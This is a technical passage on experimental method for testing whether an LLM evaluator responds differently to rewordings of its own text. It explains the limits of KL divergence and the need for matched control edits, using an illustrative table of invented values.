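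KL(p(next token | original) ‖ p(next token | paraphrase))

A positive KL is almost guaranteed, because any change to the input is likely to cause small random shifts, and KL is never negative, so shifts in different directions add up instead of cancelling. KL also doesn't show whether the probability of choosing the evaluator's text rose or fell. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 would count against a preference for the original wording and a fall from 0.60 to 0.37 would support one, but KL is about 0.1 nats in both cases.

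The size of a shift has meaning only beside the shifts that other changes produce. These values are invented, in nats:

| Change to the input | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the evaluator's text | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Replace the evaluator's text with a resample | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reword another model's text | 0.19 | 0.06 |

In both experiments, rewording the evaluator's own text shifts its predictions by 0.20 nats. In experiment A, a fresh sample from the same distribution shifts them even more, and rewording someone else's text shifts them about as much, so the evaluator is just sensitive to its input. In experiment B, rewording the evaluator's own text has more than three times the effect of rewording another model's, and the shift is also larger than the ordinary variation between samples. That would be good evidence that the evaluator responds differently to changes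 in its own text, but the experimenter would still need the verdicts to know whether it prefers the original.

The edits being compared have to be similar. A resample may differ from the original in nearly every sentence, while a synonym swap changes two words, so a swap can have a smaller effect than a resample but still an unusually large one for its size. A two-word edit is better compared with a two-word edit to another model's text, made by the same rewriter and with the same change in length. Both originals should also be sampled at the same temperature, and the other text should be machine-written, because rewording affects the log-probability of machine and human text differently.
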